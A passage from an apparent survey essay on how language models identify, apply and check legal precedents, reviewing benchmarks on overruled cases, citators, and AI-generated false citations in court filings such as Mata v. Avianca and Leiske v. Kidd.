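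Under the rules, a distinction can also count as significant when it probably wouldn't change the result. In the example about the former employee, the company had waived confidentiality. Bench-Capon and Atkinson treat a waiver as a knockout factor, which defeats the claim of a confidential relationship whatever else is true. On their view, the employee's knowledge does distinguish the two cases, but the company still loses on that issue.

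Zhang and colleagues say that models "consistently" spend more computation on wrong answers, and suggest that the models overthink. This overstates the pattern, because Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the reverse in both stages and Gemini 2.5 Flash shows almost no difference in the third. Where the pattern appears, the simplest explanation is that hard questions take longer and produce more mistakes. Researchers could check this by asking the same question many times and comparing the accuracy of the long and short answers. Thinking helped Qwen, which scored 79% with it and 30% without it in the second stage. On CaseHOLD, thinking made little consistent difference, so comparing cases under explicit rules seems to need more reasoning than choosing a holding to fit a passage.

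All of these models are from 2025, and current ones may do much better. The first-stage result is less likely to become outdated. The models could already compare two lists of facts perfectly, and they began making errors when they had to say which differences mattered.

### Recognising factors in ordinary prose

Lawyers have to identify the legal factors in a case from its story, for example by noticing that an unlocked filing cabinet is a sign of inadequate security. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for signs of this ability inside three small open models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Without changing the models, Zhang and Ashley trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to detect each of CATO's 26 factors.

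The probes required text with known factors, so a language model wrote 6,992 short passages that each expressed a chosen factor and 901 that expressed none. In one passage, a genetics company keeps its specifications "on a shared drive with no access controls", which expresses the no-security-measures factor. Other models checked the labels, and a human review of 220 passages supported the labels on 217.

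Given one passage with a factor and one without it, the probes scored the first higher at least 99.8% of the time for every factor in every model. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words, weighted by TF-IDF, was nearly perfect too. The models' internal activity therefore carries enough information to detect the factors, but that information might be no more than the usual vocabulary. Zhang and Ashley say that the result does not separate a factor from the wording that expresses it.

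To separate them, researchers would need passages that change the legal facts while keeping the wording nearly the same. Zhang and Ashley suggest security measures taken by someone other than the plaintiff, and access restrictions that have no legal significance. For example:

- "The company kept its formula on a drive with no access controls." The factor for no security measures is present.
- "The company kept its formula in a safe. Its caterer kept the lunch menu on a drive with no access controls." The familiar phrase is still there, but the factor is absent.
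- "The company pinned its formula to the wall of the lobby." The factor is present, but the familiar phrase has gone.

A word-based classifier trained on the original passages would probably get the second and third examples wrong, so a probe that got them right would be much better evidence that the model represents the legal concept.

Zhang and Ashley also broke the model's activity down into thousands of separate features and used a single feature to detect each factor. This worked less well than using all of the activity but much better than chance. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best guide to both whether someone could reverse-engineer the product and whether the defendant actually did. A lawyer has to distinguish these factors, because a defendant who could have reverse-engineered a product but bribed an employee instead has still used improper means. The model may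 distinguish them using other features. Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that a model uses the information when it answers a question. To test this, Zhang and Ashley propose suppressing a feature and checking whether the model's answers change.

### Precedents in real appeals

In *AnnoCaseLaw*, Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested whether precedents help models predict real decisions. Their dataset contains 471 negligence appeals from Illinois, Arkansas and New Mexico. Three final-year law students marked the parts of each opinion, including the facts, the relevant precedents and the court's application of the law. For 394 of the cases, three models then predicted whether the court had affirmed the decision below, reversed it, or affirmed it in part and reversed it in part. The models made these predictions first with little information and then with more. The researchers scored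 the predictions using F1, weighted by how common each outcome was.

| What the model saw | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and procedural history | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus the relevant precedents | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| All of that, plus the court's application of the law | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Adding the precedents didn't improve any of the three scores. All fell slightly, though by too little to rule out chance. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked information about what the cited cases decided, or may have had it and failed to apply it. The first explanation has some support, because when the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini to summarise the cases from their citations, the models seldom gave more than the citation itself. A lawyer who had never read the cases would also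 struggle to apply them, so a fairer test of application would supply the cited opinions in full.

The bottom row is more worrying, because the models had the court's own reasoning and still often got the result wrong. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

Predicting outcomes is also a weak test of legal reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examined model answers in 22 European Court of Human Rights cases, using three set-ups. Always answering that the state had violated someone's rights would have been right 77% of the time. Two of the set-ups matched that figure and the third beat it by one case. Yet three annotators who read the answers found marked differences in the quality of reasoning between the set-ups, which the accuracy scores barely reflected.

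### Grading whole arguments

Expert graders can look at the reasoning directly. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025), in *CourtReasoner*, gave AI research tools the legal question and facts from a real American appeal, told them which side to support, and had them write the full legal analysis. American lawyers and paralegals graded 292 of these analyses from 0 to 4 on three qualities:

- whether the cited cases were relevant;
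- whether the analysis correctly identified the conditions of each cited rule;
- whether the conclusions followed from the law and the facts.

The second quality is roughly whether the tool found the holding, and the third is roughly whether it could apply it. More than 60% of the analyses contained invalid arguments, and more than 53% cited irrelevant cases. The analyses averaged from about 1,000 to 5,000 words depending on the tool, which left plenty of room for at least one mistake. In its analysis of *Visser v. Auto Alley*, OpenAI's o3 discussed whether a judgment the parties had agreed to was enforceable. It missed the rule that such judgments cannot be appealed, which meant the court had no reason to reach that question.

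The original opinions are online, so a tool with internet access might look up the right answer. Han and colleagues tried to prevent this by deleting one fact and telling the tool to reach the same result without it. They reasoned that a tool that understood the decision would need a new argument if the deleted fact was the most important one, but could keep much the same argument if the fact was trivial. The table gives the average grades for GPT-4o Deep Research, which they tested under the widest range of conditions.

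| What the tool had to do | Analyses | Relevant citations | Conditions of the rule | Valid argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the court's side | 50 | 3.33 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| The same, without the most important fact | 15 | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| The same, without the second most important fact | 15 | 3.06 | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| The same, without the least important fact | 15 | 3.13 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
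| Support the losing side | 50 | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.25 |

Han and colleagues conclude that losing important facts makes the reasoning worse, but this tool's grades fell almost as much when it lost the least important fact as when it lost the most important one, so something else must explain most of the drop. In the deletion tests, the tool was also instructed not to cite the original case or repeat the court's method, so the higher grades in the first row may partly reflect help from the court's own opinion. If so, the lower grades better show how well the tool could argue without that help.

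The tool did worst when it argued for the side that had lost. Some of that gap is expected, because the losing side often has the weaker case and no finished opinion to borrow from. A good advocate would probably score lower on that side too, but Han and colleagues have no human scores for comparison. The graders also disagreed fairly often about whether an argument was valid, with agreement ranging from 67% to 89%.

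### When a precedent pushes the wrong way

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a model looks up similar past cases and then decides whether to approve a request under written criteria. The experiment varies the facts of those cases separately from their recorded outcomes. The model approved 55.1% of requests with no past cases, 44.1% with past cases that had been correctly approved, and 28.7% with past cases that had been correctly refused.

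The outcomes and facts of the past cases had opposite effects on the model's decisions. For each recorded outcome, the model approved fewer requests when the facts of the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved refusal. Perhaps a strong past case makes the new one look weak by comparison. A lawyer can properly set a precedent aside because its facts were stronger, but that difference is no reason to count the precedent against the applicant. The effect of the facts was about as large for requests that human judges agreed should succeed, so in those cases it moved the model away from the right answer.

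These were approvals under a policy, not court cases, and the past decisions were not binding. But a legal research tool similarly retrieves precedents and passes them to a model, and a model given the right precedent may still draw the wrong lesson from its facts.

### Models with no stake in the result

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, is more hopeful about what models could contribute. Critics often suspect that judges choose the result they want and then look for precedents to justify it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that much of law works by analogy, but Caputo points out that Sunstein never fully explains how to tell which similarities between cases matter. Caputo suggests that models could help answer this question more objectively, because they "would not be motivated by getting to particular political outcomes" when working out what connects past cases.

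Caputo describes two ways to use such a model as a check on judges. In the first, the public agrees on principles for reading precedents before anyone knows which cases they will affect. A model then uses those principles to assess whether a judge's decision is a plausible extension of the precedents the judge relied on. In the second, a classifier trained on past cases and their outcomes predicts whether a court following the same trend would find the defendant liable.

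The idea has some merit. A model has no career to protect and no political party to please. Researchers can also test it for bias in ways they can't test a judge, by giving it the same dispute a thousand times, swapping the two litigants' politics, and checking whether the answer changes.

But a model can be biased without having any motives, because it learns from opinions that judges wrote. If judges let their politics influence which similarities they found important, a classifier that predicts their decisions well will reproduce that influence. The approval experiment also shows that a model can misuse a precedent without a political motive. And Caputo acknowledges that precedents don't always determine a single answer. Under the reason model, *Marsh* leaves a court free to rule either way on the regular customer who already knew what the ticket said, so a classifier's prediction that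 the customer would win would not show that a judge who ruled for the shop had made a mistake.

Caputo also hopes that studying the internals of models will reveal how they draw analogies, and so how lawyers do. Zhang and Ashley's probes are an early step, but they have yet to show that a model represents a legal factor and not just its vocabulary. A more modest use of the idea would work even if models never settle which similarities matter. A model could list the distinctions between a precedent and a new case, and the judge would have to explain why each did or did not count. Listing distinctions is the one stage of Zhang and colleagues' test that every model passed.

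## Recognising when a precedent has been overruled or limited

A lawyer can state the holding of *Marsh v. Corner Cycles*, the invented case of the late ticket, apply it correctly to a new dispute, and still lose because a higher court has since overruled it. To check whether *Marsh* is still good law, the lawyer has to find the later decisions that mention it, work out how each one treated it, and decide whether that treatment affects the point in question.

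American lawyers do much of this checking with a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and labels how each one treated it. The best known are Shepard's, on LexisNexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. Bloomberg Law has BCite. Their publishers employ legal editors to analyse new opinions. Lawyers still need to read the later cases because, as Vanderbilt University Library warns, a negative label may concern a different issue from the one they care about. If a later court overruled *Marsh* only on how to value a lost bicycle, a citator would flag the case, but the rule about late tickets would survive.

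Most tests of language models cover only the second step. They give the model all or part of the later decision and require it to identify that decision's effect on the earlier one.

### Single sentences

In the easiest version of this task, the model reads one sentence and decides whether it overrules a precedent. Zheng and colleagues used 2,400 such sentences in 2021, alongside CaseHOLD. The sentences came from Casetext, a legal research company whose lawyers had picked out the overruling ones by hand. A program drew the rest at random from court opinions. In one overruling sentence, a court says it will "disapprove the decisions of the fourth district". The non-overruling example describes a police search that turned up a syringe in a purse.

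The BiLSTM, the older type of neural network, reached an F1 of 0.910 on this task, and Custom Legal-BERT reached 0.974. Zheng and colleagues explain that judges tend to use explicit words such as "overrule" and "disapprove", which even simple programs can detect.

The random sampling probably makes the task easier still. Fewer than 1% of cases overrule another, so a random sentence will hardly ever contain words like "overrule". A harder test would include sentences such as "Corner Cycles asks us to overrule *Marsh*, and we decline" or "The dissent would overrule *Marsh*". LegalBench uses the same 2,400 sentences for a yes-or-no task, described in Hazy Research's *overruling*, so a high score there has the same limits. The task also doesn't require a model to identify which case the court overruled.

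### Whole opinions

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of the later decision in each of 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. The pairs came from an official list, which includes a pair only if a majority of the Court explicitly stated that it was overruling the earlier case. The median length of the later decisions was 17,607 words, and the longest was 116,455.

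The models answered three questions about each pair. For the second and third, they could reply "true", "false" or "unknown".

| Question | Right answer | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which case or cases did this decision overrule? | The name of every overruled case | 71.2% | 73.3% |
| Did this decision overrule that earlier one? | Always "true" | 75.4% | 42.4% |
| Did that earlier decision overrule this one? | Always "false" | 100% | 100% |

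Zhang and colleagues found three kinds of error in the answers to the first question. Some answers were incomplete. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled both *Booth* and *Gathers*, but one model named only *Gathers*. A lawyer relying on that answer would think *Booth* was still law. Other answers named a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule. Still others named a case that appeared nowhere in the text. Asked about a 1914 decision, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case that was not decided until 1925.

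### Why models missed real overrulings

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow logical heuristics. A model can answer the third question by comparing two dates, since a court can only overrule an earlier decision, and both models answered it perfectly. They did much worse on the second question, which seems to require reading the opinion.

But the date heuristic would also have worked on the second question. In every pair, the later case overruled the earlier one, so a program that answered "true" whenever the dates allowed it would have scored 100% on both questions without reading any opinions. The models' mistakes on the second question show that they weren't consistently using this heuristic. To find out whether the models can recognise an overruling, researchers would also have to ask about earlier cases that the later opinion cites without overruling.

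Gemini's low score on the second question looks more like caution than misunderstanding. It answered "unknown" for 131 pairs and "false" for only five. When asked an open question, it had correctly named every overruled case for 173 pairs, but it confirmed only 100 pairs when given the name. It therefore didn't confirm at least 73 pairs for which it had already identified the overruled case. The prompt apparently didn't explain when to answer "unknown", and a different instruction might have changed many of these answers.

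GPT-5's mistakes are harder to excuse because it answered "false" 55 times and "unknown" only three times, although each opinion contained an explicit overruling. A wrong "false" is more dangerous than an "unknown" because it encourages a lawyer to rely on a precedent that is no longer law.

Context limits, which cap how much text a model can take in, probably explain few of the failures. Zhang and colleagues list GPT-5's limit as 128,000 tokens. The longest opinion may have exceeded that, but the median opinion would have filled only about a fifth of it. The Gemini models could take in a million tokens.

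Finding the crucial passage in a long opinion may still be difficult. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes a test by the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that removed most of this difficulty. A program located each citation in the later opinion and gave the model only the six sentences on either side. The prompt defined overruling, gave examples and told the model to reason step by step. The test used 149 overruled Supreme Court decisions and a larger number that had not been overruled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than GPT-5, found over 90% of the overrulings. This suggests that models can usually recognise an overruling once they have the right passage, although the Free Law Project had revised its prompts after seeing earlier results, which may have raised the score.

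Claude's precision was no higher than 80%, so at least a fifth of the cases it reported as overruled were not. That share would be much larger in practice, where overrulings are rarer. The test had about 15 overruled cases for every 100 others. If Claude found 90% of them with a precision of 75%, it wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the others. In a collection where only one citation in 100 was an overruling, the same rates would produce about five false alarms for every correct flag.

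### Older decisions

The age of the overruling decision made a large difference to GPT-5 on the first question, where it had to name the overruled cases.

| Date of the overruling decision | Pairs | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 53.8% | 72.3% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 82.5% | 74.7% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to archaic language and older citation styles. The earliest period has only 17 pairs, so GPT-5's 35% represents six correct answers, but GPT-5's drop between the two later periods is too large to be due to chance. Gemini's scores vary much less, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

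Memorisation is another possible explanation. Lawyers and journalists write a great deal about modern overrulings, so GPT-5's training data may have included some of the answers. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by asking the same question without supplying the opinion.

Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on these 236 pairs. The closest recent evidence comes from South Korea. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests whether models know which version of the law applies. Its 100 questions on timing include 48 about changes in precedent. Each describes a case and a later change in the law, and the model chooses the dates of the conduct and the trial that would lead to the same result. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

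At the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 33% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 46%, rising to 59% and 77% at the next setting. The models did worst when the old law applied. At the lowest setting, GPT-5 got only 5% of those questions right, far below chance, which suggests that it was applying the new rule regardless of the dates. An overruled precedent can still matter to a dispute about earlier events, so knowing that it has been overruled isn't always enough to identify the governing rule.

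### Precedents that courts limit or criticise

Later courts weaken precedents far more often than they overrule them, and the editors who label these weaker treatments often disagree. In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, examined 357 citations that at least one of the citators Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite had labelled negative. Legal Tech Monitor (2026) reports that all three citators agreed on a negative label for only 53 of them. Hellyer judged that Shepard's had missed or mislabelled 33%, KeyCite 38% and BCite 72%. Niedringhaus (2019) calls his assessment "stunning" in *Is it a “Good” Case?*. The study can't show how often all three citators miss the same problem, because it left out citations that none of them had flagged.

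Demir and Canbaz (2025), in *Validate Your Authority*, turned Hellyer's work into a test for language models. They dropped the citations on which Hellyer thought reasonable experts could disagree, and found the full text of the later opinion for 239 of the rest. The models had to choose a label from either a detailed list, with entries such as "criticized by" and "questioned by", or five broad categories. GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed labels, with 67.7% correct, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad ones, with 79.1%. The table breaks down Gemini's result. (The citations add up to more than 239 because some have more than one acceptable label.)

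| Broad category | Severity | Citations | Share Gemini found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated | 5 | 30 | 70% | 84% |
| Criticised or questioned | 4 | 49 | 55% | 79% |
| Limited or distinguished | 3 | 156 | 80% | 95% |
| Conflict noted | 2 | 16 | 75% | 35% |
| Neutral | 1 | 10 | 50% | 33% |

The overall score depends heavily on the largest category, since a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would get 65% right. Gemini did modestly better than that, but it missed nine of the 30 invalidated precedents, which a lawyer most needs to know about.

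Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, so Demir and Canbaz added a measure based on the severity scores in the table. The error for each citation is the distance between the correct score and the model's. Calling an invalidated case neutral is an error of 4 points, while calling it criticised is an error of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error on the broad categories, at 0.39.

The idea is sensible, but this version favours answers in the middle of the scale. The program that always answers "limited or distinguished" is never more than two points off, and its average error would be at most 0.51 if any acceptable label counts as correct. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had larger average errors than that, even though they were more accurate than the program. The measure also penalises calling an invalidated case neutral as much as calling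 a neutral case invalidated, although the first mistake could lose a case and the second would usually mean extra reading for a lawyer.

Some of the models' errors are debatable. One court said the rule in *In re Matthews* produced "unintended and inequitable results" and declined to follow it. The model classified this as criticism, while the answer key lists it as "not followed", which belongs to the category of limited precedents, but both descriptions are accurate.

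Another error was a genuine misreading. A claimant had interpreted *Kail v. Heckler* too broadly, and when the court corrected the claimant, the model thought it had narrowed *Kail* itself. A reader has to know how far the holding originally reached to tell a correction from a narrowing, so recognising when a precedent has been limited also depends on identifying its holding.

Demir and Canbaz give conflicting accounts of what the models read. They mention only the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case when describing the experiment, but mention the full opinion when discussing its limitations. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether models can find the relevant discussion themselves.

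Verma tested newer models on a related problem. Verma replaced a correct citation with a case that the correctly cited opinion had distinguished or criticised, then asked whether the new citation supported the point. GPT-5.4 caught 74% of the distinguished cases without reasoning and 97% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 91% of the distinguished cases and 81% of the criticised ones, and rejected no valid citations. Each set of replacements had fewer than 40 examples. A model could also succeed by noticing that the case did not support the point, without recognising how a court had treated it.

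A larger test is in preparation. Gao (2025), in *Citator Expert Annotation Project*, reports that Free Law Project volunteers had analysed more than 7,600 citations in Supreme Court opinions. At least two experts review each citation, and a third breaks ties. If the experts can't agree, they label the citation "ambiguous". A model could therefore get credit for recognising a doubtful case, which isn't possible in Demir and Canbaz's test.

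### Finding the later decision

In all these tests, someone has already found the relevant decision. Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) left that to the model in *CaseFacts*. They wrote plain-language claims about Supreme Court law and asked GPT-4o whether each was supported, refuted or based on an overruled case. It got 60.0% right from memory and 57.4% with web search. Always answering "supported" would have scored 56%. Only 43 of the 500 claims concerned overruled cases, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well the model recognises them, but unrestricted web search is no substitute for a citator.

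Some companies are building citators on language models. Legal Tech Monitor describes one from Filevine, in which a lawyer highlights a passage and the system searches for later opinions that undercut it. The system compares reasoning as well as following citations, so it can find contradictory decisions that don't cite each other. However, a lawyer who checks one passage may not learn that a higher court reversed the case on another point. Filevine's chief executive says the product performs at least as well as the leading citators, but the evaluation Legal Tech Monitor describes covers a companion tool for checking briefs.

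A model given the output of an existing citator may repeat the citator's mistakes. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet technical standards, which newer documents often replace. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of an old standard and its replacement, and had to spot that an answer cited the old one. With only this information, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When Shah and colleagues added an incomplete record that listed the old standards as still in force, Gemini caught one, and GPT-5.5's count fell from 23 to nine.

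When warned that the record might be incomplete, both models recovered most of the catches they had lost, but they also went back to raising false alarms about standards that a newer document had only amended. Court opinions are much longer and harder to compare than these summaries, so the effect in law could be larger or smaller. Hellyer found that citators had missed or mislabelled many negative treatments, so a legal tool should at least not present a clean citator report to a model as proof that a case is still good law.

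## Misstated holdings in court filings and tools that check them

When a lawyer puts a wrong holding in a court filing, the other side has to answer it and the judge may rely on it. False citations in filings drafted with AI either name an invented case or misstate a holding by citing a real case for a proposition it does not support.

*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York decision, involved both invented and misrepresented cases. Two lawyers had filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted the text of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such errors, also lists seven misrepresented cases in the *Mata* filings.

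Demir reports that Charlotin's database covered 2,203 matters by 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

These figures don't measure how often AI-drafted filings contain errors, because Charlotin generally includes a matter only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material. The database probably misses more misstated holdings than invented cases, since someone has to read the cited opinion to notice a misstatement. Lawyers may also have made some of the misstatements themselves, without AI. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the database lists the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of them.

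### Why a real case is harder to check

Suppose a brief cites *Marsh v. Corner Cycles*, the invented case of the late ticket, as "holding that a repair shop is liable for any loss of a customer's goods". A database search would confirm that the case exists and that the name and page number are right. But the shop in *Marsh* had admitted carelessness, so the court never ruled on when a shop is liable. To catch the error, someone has to read the opinion and work out what the court decided. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* likewise says that a database lookup can expose an invented case or a mismatched name, but that a checker needs the opinion to catch a misquotation or a misstated holding.

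Misstatements also vary in degree. A brief that cites *Marsh* for the rule that customers cannot agree to terms they had no chance to read states the holding broadly, but in the court's own words. A brief that cites it as holding that a notice on the wall protects a shop presents a tentative dictum as a rule. Citing an invented case is always an error, but lawyers may argue for a broad reading of a real one, so a checker has to distinguish advocacy from error. Lawyers would disagree about where to draw that line in some cases.

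Newer models invent fewer cases than the first chatbots did, though the improvement has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had mismatched names. The rate fell to 1.2% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. The study did not count misstated holdings, so the true error rates were higher. Newer models also cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones, so their citations take more work to check.

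### A correction that kept the false law

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery about the advance payment of legal fees, a misstated holding survived a correction. The judge describes what happened in an order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026).

On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief. Five days later the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing. He also filed a corrected brief, in which he removed the quotation marks around the erroneous statements of law but kept the statements.

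One of them concerned *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 Delaware decision. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that fiduciaries (people who must act in someone else's interests) almost always have financial stakes aligned with those of the organisations they serve. Will found no such principle in *Perconti*, which is about using company money for personal benefit.

Removing the quotation marks made the remaining errors harder to find. A reader can search *Perconti* for a quoted sentence and see that it isn't there, but a paraphrase might correspond to any passage, so checking it means reading the whole opinion.

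The defendants complained that the new brief still misdescribed the cases. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the authorities "are real" and supported his arguments, and that the defendants should have raised the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. She ordered him to explain why he had kept the flawed propositions and whether he had personally read the opinions when he corrected the brief.

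Despite the errors, Will decided the fee issue in favour of the lawyer's clients on 2 February and left open what to do about the brief. In November she fined him $2,500 for lack of care but did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, adds that he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the tool, Perplexity Enterprise. He had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

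Vaquill describes an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. In an earlier case, *An v. Archblock*, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found that a motion about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, relied on a real decision that did not involve discovery.

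### Testing automatic citation checkers

LePhantomCite, Liu and colleagues' test of citation checkers, has 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT to draft them. The researchers planted errors in half of those excerpts. The other 300 texts are chatbot answers from Dahl and colleagues' experiment on recalling holdings.

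The main system tested was an agent, a model that can take a series of actions on its own. For each excerpt, it could take up to 30 steps to search legal databases and the web, read opinions, and note which citations it had confirmed. The table shows how the researchers created each type of error and how many the agent caught when it used GPT-5.

| Error | How the researchers made it | Share GPT-5 caught |
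|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Changed the citation to implausible values | Over 80% |
| Mismatched name | Swapped in the name or citation of another real case | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page number, for example from 514 to 511 | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% |
| Misstated holding | Changed the meaning of the stated holding, or used a chatbot's wrong answer | 83.2% |

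Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of its alerts pointed to a real error (its precision). Its F1 was 55.0%. Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8 had the best F1, 68.8%, with higher precision than recall. The next table shows how many alerts both results would mean for a set of documents containing 100 errors.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
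| Errors caught | 84 | 63 |
| Errors missed | 16 | 37 |
| False alerts | 122 | 20 |

About three in five of GPT-5's alerts were false, but it caught 21 or 22 errors that Claude Code missed, with roughly five extra false alerts for each. That may be a good trade for a lawyer about to sign an appeal brief. A law clerk screening hundreds of briefs might prefer Claude Code, because people who see mostly false alerts tend to stop reading them carefully. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so it can't determine which tool is better for a particular user.

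False alerts would be a bigger problem in practice, because about a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error and most real briefs presumably have far fewer. If the test documents have the same mix as the whole dataset, GPT-5 raised roughly 40 false alerts for every 100 correct citations. In a brief with 100 citations, five of them wrong, it would catch about four errors and raise 38 false alerts, so only about one alert in ten would be real. However, some of the alerts counted as false may be correct. The agent also found more than ten mistakes made by the original lawyers, and the scoring may count an alert as false if it flags an error the researchers did not plant.

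The GPT-5 agent reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the test excerpts, partly because it repeated searches that had already failed. The excerpts had a median of only two citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000.

### How well the checkers read holdings

The 83.2% for misstated holdings is encouraging, but it depends on how the researchers made the errors. In one example, the original brief stated that certain rules "cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge", meaning a claim by a worker whose employer fired them in revenge. The altered version extends this to any private policies and adds that this is Kansas law. A changed sentence like this may no longer fit the argument around it, so a checker could detect it without reading the cited opinion.

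Only 42 of the chatbots' 300 answers were correct, so a program that flagged every answer would catch all the misstatements and be right 86% of the time. Neither source includes the errors lawyers may find hardest to judge, such as a dictum that a brief presents as a holding. GPT-5's score is therefore better evidence that it can catch plain falsehoods than that it can recognise an overstated holding.

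The agent had to find each opinion as well as read it. Verma tested only the reading, by giving models the cited text. One version of the test replaced the correct citation with another case cited nearby in the same court opinion. The new case was real and on a related subject but did not support the point, much like the authorities in *Leiske*. The 14 model configurations caught between 74% and 93% of these swaps. GPT-4o caught 92% but also rejected 35% of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 81% and rejected only 4%. There was much the same trade-off between missed errors and false alerts even when the models were given the right text.

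A checker may also fail to rely on the text it is given. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested models on claims that were supported, refuted or not found in a legal source. Demir summarises the result as showing that a model's prior knowledge can override the text a user provides. For example, a model might accept that *Donoghue v Stevenson* imposed a duty of care on manufacturers of all products, because later courts read it that way, even if the passage provided covers only food and drink. Users would find this especially hard to notice because the model would usually be right about famous cases.

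Demir and Canbaz also found that difficult claims tend to be ones that some models get wrong and others get right, so comparing the answers of two models, as in Demir's later agreement rule, can reduce wrong citations.

### Research tools sold to lawyers

Legal publishers try to prevent false citations with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a legal database and then writes its answer from what it finds. *Hallucination-Free?* tested three such products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries. In one answer, the Westlaw tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. The statement of law it attributed to that paragraph was probably also wrong, given a Supreme Court holding.

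Retrieval makes invented cases less likely because the system starts from real documents. It helps less with misstated holdings, since the model still has to work out what the court held in each case. These products have changed since the evaluation first appeared in 2024, and there seems to be no comparable independent test of their current versions.

The recent evidence comes from court orders instead. Demir cites *Mercante v. Tarzia*, an October 2026 order from a federal court in New York. The person who wrote the filings relied on Westlaw's AI for statements of law and admitted not checking them. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the American entries involving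 lawyers, and roughly 30 to 40 of those involved a product sold to lawyers. These cases show that the problem persists, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many lawyers use each product without trouble.

### What courts and rule-makers require

Courts have mostly applied existing duties. Under Delaware's Rule 11, anyone who files a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or claims. Will held that a lawyer cannot delegate this inquiry to a paralegal, let alone an AI program.

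In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court called it "a fundamental duty of attorneys" to read the authorities they cite and determine that those authorities support the propositions in the filing. Confirming that a case exists does not satisfy that duty. Another California court applied the duty in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, which Reason excerpted in July 2026. A lawyer had used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. He planned to have a paralegal check them, but the two misunderstood each other and neither checked them. The court fined him $1,500 and wrote that the plan would have been inappropriate even if the paralegal had done so, because no lawyer was going to read the cases.

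Rule-makers are now writing such duties down, with some differences in what they cover:

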